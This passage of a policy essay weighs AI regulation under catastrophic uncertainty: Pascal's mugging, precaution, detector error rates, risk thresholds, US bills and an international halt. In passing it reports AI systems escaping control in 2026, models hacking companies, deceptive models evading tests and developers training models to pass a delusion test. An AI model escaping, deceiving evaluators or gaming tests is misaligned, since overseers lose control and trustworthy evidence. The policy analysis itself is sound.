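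The theorem also requires the tail to be fat enough. Nordhaus examined falls in output over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 and found that the worst declines were too rare for the theorem to apply, unless people are more averse to risk than economists normally observe. This is useful evidence about wars and depressions, but it is weak evidence about AI because the data include nothing like extinction.

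Nordhaus also pointed out that Weitzman's model includes no policies. If nothing could stop the very largest asteroids, they shouldn't affect how much we spend on asteroid defense. Similarly, however terrible the worst case for AI is, a rule is valuable only to the extent that it makes that case less likely.

Nordhaus and Weitzman disagreed less than this suggests. Nordhaus concluded that extreme events need careful attention, and mentioned "robotic enslavement" as one possibility. Weitzman (2011) told critics that he was far more committed to his basic ideas than to the particular mathematics. Quiggin (2017) found that most of the cost of carbon emissions comes from the possibility that the climate is unusually sensitive to them, even without fat tails or outcomes with a probability of 1% or less. A policymaker can therefore give great weight to bad outcomes without assuming that expected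 losses are infinite.

### Pascal's mugging

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. They rely on the precautionary principle, under which states should not postpone preventive measures for lack of scientific certainty if the delay could have irreversible consequences. They note that experts disagree about the probability of extinction but generally accept that it isn't zero.

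Requiring only that a risk be "not zero" sets a very low bar, as *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) illustrates. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic with 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that this is true, so his expected gain is 100 happy days. The money in his wallet is worth only one happy day to him, so he hands it over.

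In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour adapts the mugger story to human extinction. A stranger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal that buying him a beer will save humanity, because the brewery also makes vaccines and is £2 short on its electricity bill. The descendant gives this a one in a quadrillion chance. But ten quadrillion people might live in the future, so the beer saves ten lives on average. He can invent a similar story about almost anything he does, including which shop he drives to, so tiny differences in the chance of extinction would decide almost all his choices.

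The estimates for AI are not tiny in this sense. The superforecasters' 0.38% is about 38 trillion times the chance Pascal gave the mugger of keeping his promise. The case for precaution also doesn't depend on counting quadrillions of future people, since the expected toll among people already alive is large enough. Because the number of people alive today is fixed, that toll can't be raised without limit to outweigh doubts, as the mugger's promise can.

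The objection is stronger against individual safeguards. Even if the chance of extinction is 3%, a particular safeguard might reduce it by only one in a trillion, and its supporters might have no evidence for even that. According to the philosopher Hopster, scholars of the precautionary principle all seem to agree that it applies only to threats that are realistic possibilities. Regulators should apply the same test to the claim that a safeguard would help, and expect its supporters to explain how the disaster could happen and how the safeguard would interrupt it.

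### The dangers of delay

Precaution can also be an argument against delay. Advanced AI might prevent some other catastrophe, and Sunstein describes possible "miracles" as the mirror image of worst cases. A country that slows its own developers might let less careful developers elsewhere take the lead.

How much a delay in AI matters depends on which other catastrophe the AI might prevent. An asteroid of a size that hits Earth about once in 100 million years has about a 1 in 100 million chance of hitting during a one-year delay. The superforecasters' estimate of the risk from AI is about 1 in 20,000 a year, so asteroids are a poor reason to hurry. Pandemics are a better reason because they are much more likely, but vaccines and wastewater monitoring don't require superintelligence.

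The danger from less careful developers is harder to dismiss. It is a strong argument against a long pause by one company or country, but a weaker one against a rule that binds all the leading developers or a safeguard that hardly slows them down.

Spending on precautions raises a similar problem. Sunstein imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes with unknown odds, as well as other very bad hazards, some with a 90% chance of happening. If it spends everything on the worst cases, it will have nothing left for the very likely hazards. Society therefore has to divide its money and attention between AI and other dangers.

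The philosopher Vredenburgh points out that precaution can give opposite answers about a single model release and a series of releases. A single slightly better model adds very little risk and may bring large benefits, so a cautious regulator would probably allow it. The same regulator might forbid the whole series. Vredenburgh finds nothing in the precautionary principle that settles whether to assess each release or the series as a whole.

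A regulator that rules on every release could set a limit on their combined risk. If the limit were 0.1% and each release added 0.01%, developers could make about ten releases before they had to reduce the risk further. The regulator would need risk estimates to do this, but it couldn't unknowingly approve a large danger in small steps.

### Which decisions can wait?

Both sides can argue for waiting for better evidence. US guidance in force until 2023 let agencies consider postponing a rule while they collected data, but warned that delay has costs. An AI company could cite this guidance to ask the government to hold off on regulating, and critics could use the same reasoning to ask the company to delay releasing its model.

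It makes sense to postpone whichever step is harder to undo until there is better evidence, and to let reversible uses of AI go ahead. A government can repeal a testing rule, and a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026. But a company can't recall copies that people have downloaded, and nobody could reverse a permanent loss of control over AI.

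The value of waiting depends on what people would learn. Suppose a system would do 1,000 units of harm if it is dangerous, and a year of study, whose drawbacks equal 5 units of harm, would reveal the danger in time. Waiting is better if the chance of danger is above 0.5%. If the study would catch only half of dangerous systems, the chance must be above 1%. If it would reveal nothing, waiting is never better. The regulator only needs to judge whether the chance of danger is above or below the threshold, not estimate it exactly.

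Waiting can also do irreversible harm, such as deaths that AI could have prevented. Weitzman saw the same difficulty with climate change, where greenhouse gases accumulate but money spent on clean technology may be partly wasted. He added that the climate responds so slowly that people may learn of the danger too late. With AI, the worry is that developers might have very little time between the first clear warning and a disaster.

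### How safety engineers avoid an infinite loss

Feakins and colleagues point out that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing extinction, the severity in an ordinary risk assessment would appear infinite. Any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinity, so every project with some chance of causing extinction would look equally bad, and cutting that chance from 1% to one in a billion would appear to achieve nothing.

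Safety engineers focus on reducing the risk instead. They first try to eliminate the hazard. If they can't, they make it less likely or less harmful and record the risk that remains. The person responsible for the system then decides whether to accept that risk or spend more on reducing it. Feakins and colleagues apply this approach to a model's knowledge of weapons. A developer can't remove every dangerous fact from the training data, so it trains the model to refuse harmful requests, then adds other safeguards because the model sometimes fails to refuse.

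Under ALARP, engineers can stop reducing a risk when further reduction would cost grossly more than it gained. But this works only if the loss is finite, because no safeguard could be too expensive if extinction were infinitely bad. If each of eight billion lives is valued at $10 million, the loss would be $80 quadrillion. A safeguard that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million would then be worth $80 billion, and one that lowered it by one in a billion would be worth $80 million. A developer should pay $50 million for either, but could reasonably refuse to pay $80 billion for the second.

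## Which stricter standards have been proposed, and would they work?

Some proposals would probably work. Testing chatbots in long conversations and making companies report serious incidents are fairly cheap ways to reduce psychological harm. For catastrophic harm, the strongest US bills would let the government block a dangerous model, but nobody can yet reliably test whether a model is dangerous. Congress has not passed any of these bills.

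### Testing chatbots in long conversations

Olisaeloka and colleagues want frontier developers to test models for risks to mental health, including sycophancy, before release. A binding version would bar a company from releasing a model that did badly in long conversations with users who are becoming delusional until it had corrected the behavior. Running such a test is cheap, as DelusionEval shows. Collecting new conversations and paying clinicians to check the results would cost more, but still very little compared with training a frontier model.

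The main problem is that developers could train a model to handle the delusions in the test without making it safer for anyone else. An independent evaluator could make this harder by keeping some test conversations secret and replacing them regularly. The evaluator would need recent chat logs from the companies, which raises a privacy problem unless users agree to share them.

### Interrupting users in crisis

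Olisaeloka and colleagues also want chatbots to detect unusually heavy use and remind users to take a break or go to sleep. When a user shows signs of a crisis, they want the company to connect the user quickly to human support. Either step might stop the chatbot and the user from reinforcing each other's ideas.

Any such system will miss some people in crisis and interrupt others who are well. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, or 700 in every million, show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. The table shows how four hypothetical detectors would perform at that rate.

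| Detector | Real cases found | Real cases missed | People wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds 90% of cases, wrongly flags 1% of others | 630 | 70 | 9,993 | 6% |
| Finds 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 630 | 70 | 999 | 39% |
| Finds 60%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 420 | 280 | 100 | 81% |
| The first detector, then a second check | 567 | 133 | 500 | 53% |

The first detector is wrong in 94% of its flags, even though it sounds accurate, because healthy users outnumber those who need help by more than 1,000 to one. The second check in the last row confirms 90% of the real cases and removes 95% of the false alarms, but it misses 63 more people who need help.

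False alarms also accumulate. If the company ran the first detector every week and its errors were independent, 41% of healthy users would get at least one false alarm within a year. In practice, the detector would probably flag the same people repeatedly, such as novelists who write about madness.

How many false alarms are acceptable depends on the intervention they trigger. If an intervention prevents a serious episode in one of every 20 people correctly flagged, the first detector would wrongly interrupt about 317 people for each episode prevented, and the two-stage system about 18. Showing 317 people an unnecessary reminder to take a break would do little harm, but sending the police to their homes would be intolerable.

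Human support is expensive at this scale. With 800 million weekly users, the first detector would produce about 8.5 million flags a week. If a trained person spent five minutes on each, the company would need roughly 17,700 full-time staff, compared with about 1,800 for the two-stage system. It therefore makes sense to use gentle prompts when the evidence is weak and save human help for the clearer cases. Ending a conversation is riskier than handing it to a person, because a suicidal user may have nobody else to talk to.

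### Age checks and incident reports

An age check lets a company apply stricter rules to minors. Companies can ask for identification, which is intrusive, or estimate a user's age, which causes errors. Suppose a service has 90 million adult users and 10 million minors, and its age estimates are wrong for 5% of adults and 10% of minors. It would put 4.5 million adults under teenagers' rules until they proved their age, and give a million minors the adult version. Age checks might still be worthwhile to prevent teenage suicides, but they would do little about AI psychosis, since many recorded cases involve adults.

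Mandatory incident reports would help people of any age by showing regulators and developers when a product has become more dangerous. Even incomplete reporting could do this. If a chatbot triggered 10,000 delusional episodes a year and companies reported only 5% of them, a regulator would get about 42 reports a month. An update that doubled the risk would raise the number to about 83, far more than chance would explain. But news coverage could also cause a jump by making families more likely to complain, so the regulator would have to check the chat logs before blaming the update.

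Companies may not report incidents if the law is unclear about which ones it covers. The EU already requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software distribution service. OpenAI also hasn't said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. The institute thinks uncertainty about what the duty covers may be part of the reason, and wants regulators to interpret it more broadly and give companies stronger incentives to report voluntarily. A law on psychological harm would also need to specify clearly what companies must report, such as a hospital admission or death after a conversation in which the chatbot endorsed a delusion.

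### Common thresholds for catastrophic harm

Companies currently define their own capability thresholds, so outsiders can't easily compare them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) shows that three companies treat cyberattacks differently. OpenAI's threshold depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm it would add. Anthropic had left its cyber threshold undecided, then dropped the category in February 2026. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's, and Anthropic would have no cyber threshold to apply.

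The researchers propose a shared minimum and a shared way to measure it, which would make it harder for one company to gain an advantage by choosing a weaker threshold. Companies could still set stricter ones. For misuse, the method estimates how much harm a model would add each year:

1. For each type of attack, multiply the number of attempts by the chance of success and the damage per success.
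2. Do this with and without AI, and subtract to find the added harm.
3. Add up the results for all types of attack.
4. Adjust for how the company releases the model.

As in other risk models, analysts calculate an attack's chance of success by multiplying the chances that each phase succeeds. They also account for alternative methods within a phase. For example, if tricking an employee gets an attacker into a network 30% of the time and exploiting a software flaw works 20% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 44%.

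The last adjustment is a multiplier that is 1 for a model available to the public online, lower for restricted access, and sometimes higher than 1 for open weights. Anyone can download a model with open weights, copy it and remove its safeguards. In the earlier example of 100 criminal groups, AI added $500 million a year in expected damage. If the multiplier were 0.2 for vetted customers and 3 for open weights, the added damage would be $100 million with vetted customers and $1.5 billion with open weights. Under a limit of $1 billion, the company could offer the model online but not publish its weights.

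The method relies on uncertain inputs. Anterola and colleagues put the world's cybercrime damage at about $500 billion a year, but the plausible range runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A model that increased the total by 0.3% would add $1.5 billion on the central estimate, but only $300 million at the low end. The same model could therefore break or meet the $1 billion limit, depending on which estimate of existing damage is used. The researchers chose the other inputs themselves as illustrations. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to set any limit, so companies would have to keep using capability thresholds there.

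For automated AI research, the method measures the pace of progress instead of harm, because faster research could make many different dangers worse. A regulator would establish the normal trend in AI progress and check whether a new model breaks it. This is close to Anthropic's threshold of twice the normal pace, but every company would use the same measure. The regulator would have to keep the trend fixed, because recalculating it every year would make a steady acceleration look normal. Even with a fixed trend, the regulator would detect an acceleration only after it had happened.

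### The three main bills in Congress

In September 2026, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation, Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media asked the Senate to let the government, not companies, set binding safety standards. The coalition also demanded mandatory independent audits and no weakening of state laws (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). Members of Congress have since put forward three substantial proposals, which *The strongest AI bills yet* compares (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

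| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Trahan (Democrat) | Sen. Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Jacobs and Beyer (Democrats) and Maloy (Republican) |
| Status in early December 2026 | Revised bill, not passed | Introduced 3 December | Discussion draft, released 2 December |
| Who tests the models? | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
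| Rule for release | No binding federal standards, but the government can block a dangerous model | Developers need approval | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block them |

All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place. In September, Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a Senate draft that would instead have overridden state AI laws. None of the three bills is likely to pass soon. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of those 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. Bills that haven't passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them.

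**Approval before release.** Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system. He had argued in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), that Congress let technology companies regulate themselves on social media and must not do so again. In 2025, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal had already proposed mandatory testing by the Department of Energy before release, with steep daily fines for violations, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

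Requiring approval could prevent catastrophic misuse. It could also prevent some losses of control if tests can detect deceptive models. Companies would have to spend time on the process, and users would wait longer for better models. Approval would not prevent a model from escaping during testing or causing damage inside the company before the company applies.

Approval can also become arbitrary. After the government restricted several models in 2026, senators wrote to the administration asking it to publish its process and standards. They argued that clear standards would strengthen national security because companies and their customers would know the rules (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026). A licensing law could fix this by stating what developers must show, when officials must decide and how a company can appeal.

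**Evaluators inside companies.** The draft SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test models both before a company uses them internally and before it releases them. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs's complaint that companies write their own rules while their models hack other companies. Evaluators on site could see failed tests and unreleased models that a company might leave out of a report.

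The government would have to hire people whom AI companies pay very well, and protect the secrets they learned. Evaluators who work beside a company's staff for years may also start to share its outlook. Rotating them between companies would help, though it would spread trade secrets more widely.

**Liability.** The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, such as the attack on Hugging Face. Suppose a developer faces a 1% yearly chance of causing $10 billion in damage. Its expected liability is $100 million a year, so a safeguard that halves the chance is worth up to $50 million a year to the company. Without liability, the safeguard would still protect potential victims, but the company would have less reason to pay for it.

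Liability works poorly for the largest disasters. If a company could pay at most $100 billion before going bankrupt, it would have no more financial reason to prevent a $1 trillion disaster than a $100 billion one, and nobody could sue after an extinction.

**Limits on growth.** The SAFE AI Act draft is also the first bill to address the speed of AI progress directly, according to Hashim and colleagues. Under the draft, the federal testing center CAISI could make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or limit inputs such as computing power. It could also require "meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. These powers are meant to keep new dangers from arriving faster than safeguards.

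These limits could have the biggest downside of any part of the bill, since they would slow useful progress along with dangerous progress. They also require a reliable measure of growth. Limits on computing power are easier to check, but better algorithms let companies do more with the same chips. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a developer with the same computing power could do the equivalent of 27 times as much training after three years.

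Most of the draft's measures would start 18 months after it became law. If AI progress ran at double its normal pace, developers would make three years' worth of progress in that time. The power to order an emergency halt would start almost immediately, so the government could respond to an obvious danger, but at first it would have to do so without the evaluators in place.

The revised FRONTIER Act requires the least of developers. Reps. Obernolte, Franklin and Trahan proposed the original bill in July. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), it would have made large developers publish and follow a safety framework, register with the government and undergo a yearly independent audit. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, describes that version as mainly about visibility, backed by an emergency power. Its requirements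 would have cost developers little, but a company that openly accepted a high risk might have met many of them.

Enforcement was another weakness. Strict rules achieve little if the office that applies them has no experts or money. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the July bill did not mention CAISI and gave the main powers to an under secretary whom the Commerce Secretary could appoint without Senate confirmation.

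### An international halt

Yudkowsky and Soares think none of this is enough, and they want an international treaty to stop the development of more powerful AI. In their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they suggest that nobody should be allowed to have more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. They would also ban publishing research on more powerful AI techniques. If diplomacy fails, they want countries to be willing to destroy a data center that breaks the rules.

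If it worked, a halt would reduce the risk of extinction by preventing anyone from building a system that could cause it, without relying on evaluators to recognize a dangerous model. But people would forgo most of the benefits of more advanced AI for as long as the halt lasted, and the United States and China would have to trust the monitoring. Countries could cheat, and an attack on a data center could start a war. As algorithms improved, the limit on chips would have to fall, until it covered computers that ordinary businesses own.

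Its supporters can reply that the most advanced chips are easier to track than most weapons materials because only a few companies can make them, and that no government would benefit from losing control of AI. Governments could start by tracking chips and agreeing on how to verify a halt. These steps would cost much less than a halt and would let governments act quickly if the evidence became worse.

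More limited versions exist. On 7 December, California lawmakers introduced bills for a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and for emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). California can't stop development elsewhere, but several leading developers are based there. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* welcomes the federal bill in its title, partly because the bill would make the government assess whether AI could reach superintelligence and consider options as drastic as nationalization.

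### Building resilience instead

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor propose concentrating instead on making society better able to withstand harm. They oppose restrictions meant to keep powerful AI in a few hands, which they expect to become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper. They also worry that a society that relies on a few companies will be unprepared if one of them fails.

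Their argument is strongest for misuse. A request for a model to write a persuasive email often looks the same whether it comes from a salesperson or a criminal, but an email provider can scan for suspicious links and senders. Companies that make DNA to order can likewise screen for dangerous sequences. These defenses work even against attackers who use foreign or stolen models, or no AI at all.

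Resilience would help with AI psychosis too. Olisaeloka and colleagues recommend that clinicians routinely ask new patients with psychosis about chatbot use, and that families learn warning signs such as social withdrawal. Doctors could then treat people sooner, although a better chatbot might have kept some of them from becoming ill.

The approach is weaker where a defense takes years to build or the first failure is fatal. Better hospitals won't help much against an AI system that people can no longer shut down. Narayanan and Kapoor think ordinary controls, such as monitoring and limits on what a system can access, will prevent this loss of control, but the escapes of 2026 show that companies don't always apply them well.

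Society can both restrict AI models and build defenses against their misuse. If criminals would get a comparable open-weight model a year after the first company built one, restricting the first model would give hospitals and power companies a year to fix their software, but the delay would help only if they used it.

### Would China or open-weight models defeat the rules?

Opponents of strict US rules warn that China would gain ground. How much it gained would depend on whether a rule slowed releases or research. If US developers were eight months ahead, a two-month review before each release would cut the lead among released models to six months, but the lead would not shrink further as long as research continued during the reviews. A rule that slowed research by a quarter would shrink the lead by three months every year and eliminate it in less than three years.

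The objection is therefore strongest against limits on growth that bind only US companies. Supporters can answer that winning the race is worthless if the winner loses control of its system, but that is a good answer only if limiting US companies makes a loss of control less likely overall.

Open-weight models are harder to regulate. A US law could stop a US company from publishing a dangerous model, but people could download one from abroad, remove its safeguards and run it privately. Rules for large online services would still protect the many people who use those services and never download a model.

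California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to build a full shutdown capability into their models and made them liable for critical harms they caused or enabled. The shutdown rule provoked a dispute over its effect on open-source developers, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Openly available models let independent researchers study AI and give customers alternatives to the largest companies. A rule based on expected harm would preserve most of these benefits, because it would restrict only the models that became too dangerous when anyone could alter them.

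### Would large companies benefit?

Compliance costs can protect large companies from competition. If audits and reports cost $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue and 20% for one with $100 million. The July version of the FRONTIER Act addressed this by varying its requirements by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But a small company could still build a dangerous model if better algorithms made training cheap, so the rules for the most dangerous capabilities should apply to all developers.

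Large companies can also shape the rules in their own favor. In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considers the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks it might have made dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they are now. A company's support for regulation is therefore not evidence that a particular bill is strict.

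### Are the tests good enough?

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules, including evaluations of severe risks and independent audits, depend on methods that don't yet exist. Ziosi and colleagues add that most risk-management standards for AI were written for systems with a narrow purpose, and that most organizations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their models.

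A weak test is still useful, as long as nobody treats a pass as proof of safety. Suppose five of every 100 models are dangerous, and a test catches three of them but also fails ten of the 95 safe ones. A model that passes has about a 2.3% chance of being dangerous, down from 5% but still far above the limits for reactors or dams. The test also delays ten safe models to stop three dangerous ones, which is worthwhile only if the dangerous ones would do much more harm than the delays.

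Regulators can also require safeguards that don't depend on predicting a model's behavior. An inspector can check whether a company protects its models from theft, keeps complete logs, limits internet access during training and can shut a system down quickly. These checks wouldn't show that a model was safe, but they would address weaknesses that contributed to the escapes of 2026.

### Have rules changed what developers do?

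The clearest evidence is OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress quotes Altman calling this "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. It also quotes a report that the administration approved a broad launch on 8 July. There is no public evidence that the delay made GPT-5.6 safer.

Disclosure laws have changed what companies publish, as OpenAI's governance framework shows. But publishing a framework is easier than holding back a product, and the RubyGems case suggests that a duty to report can fail when its scope is unclear.

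The White House's SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, Hashim and colleagues report. It will be easy to verify that a company has hired an auditor, but harder to find out whether it delays or changes a model because of what the auditor finds.
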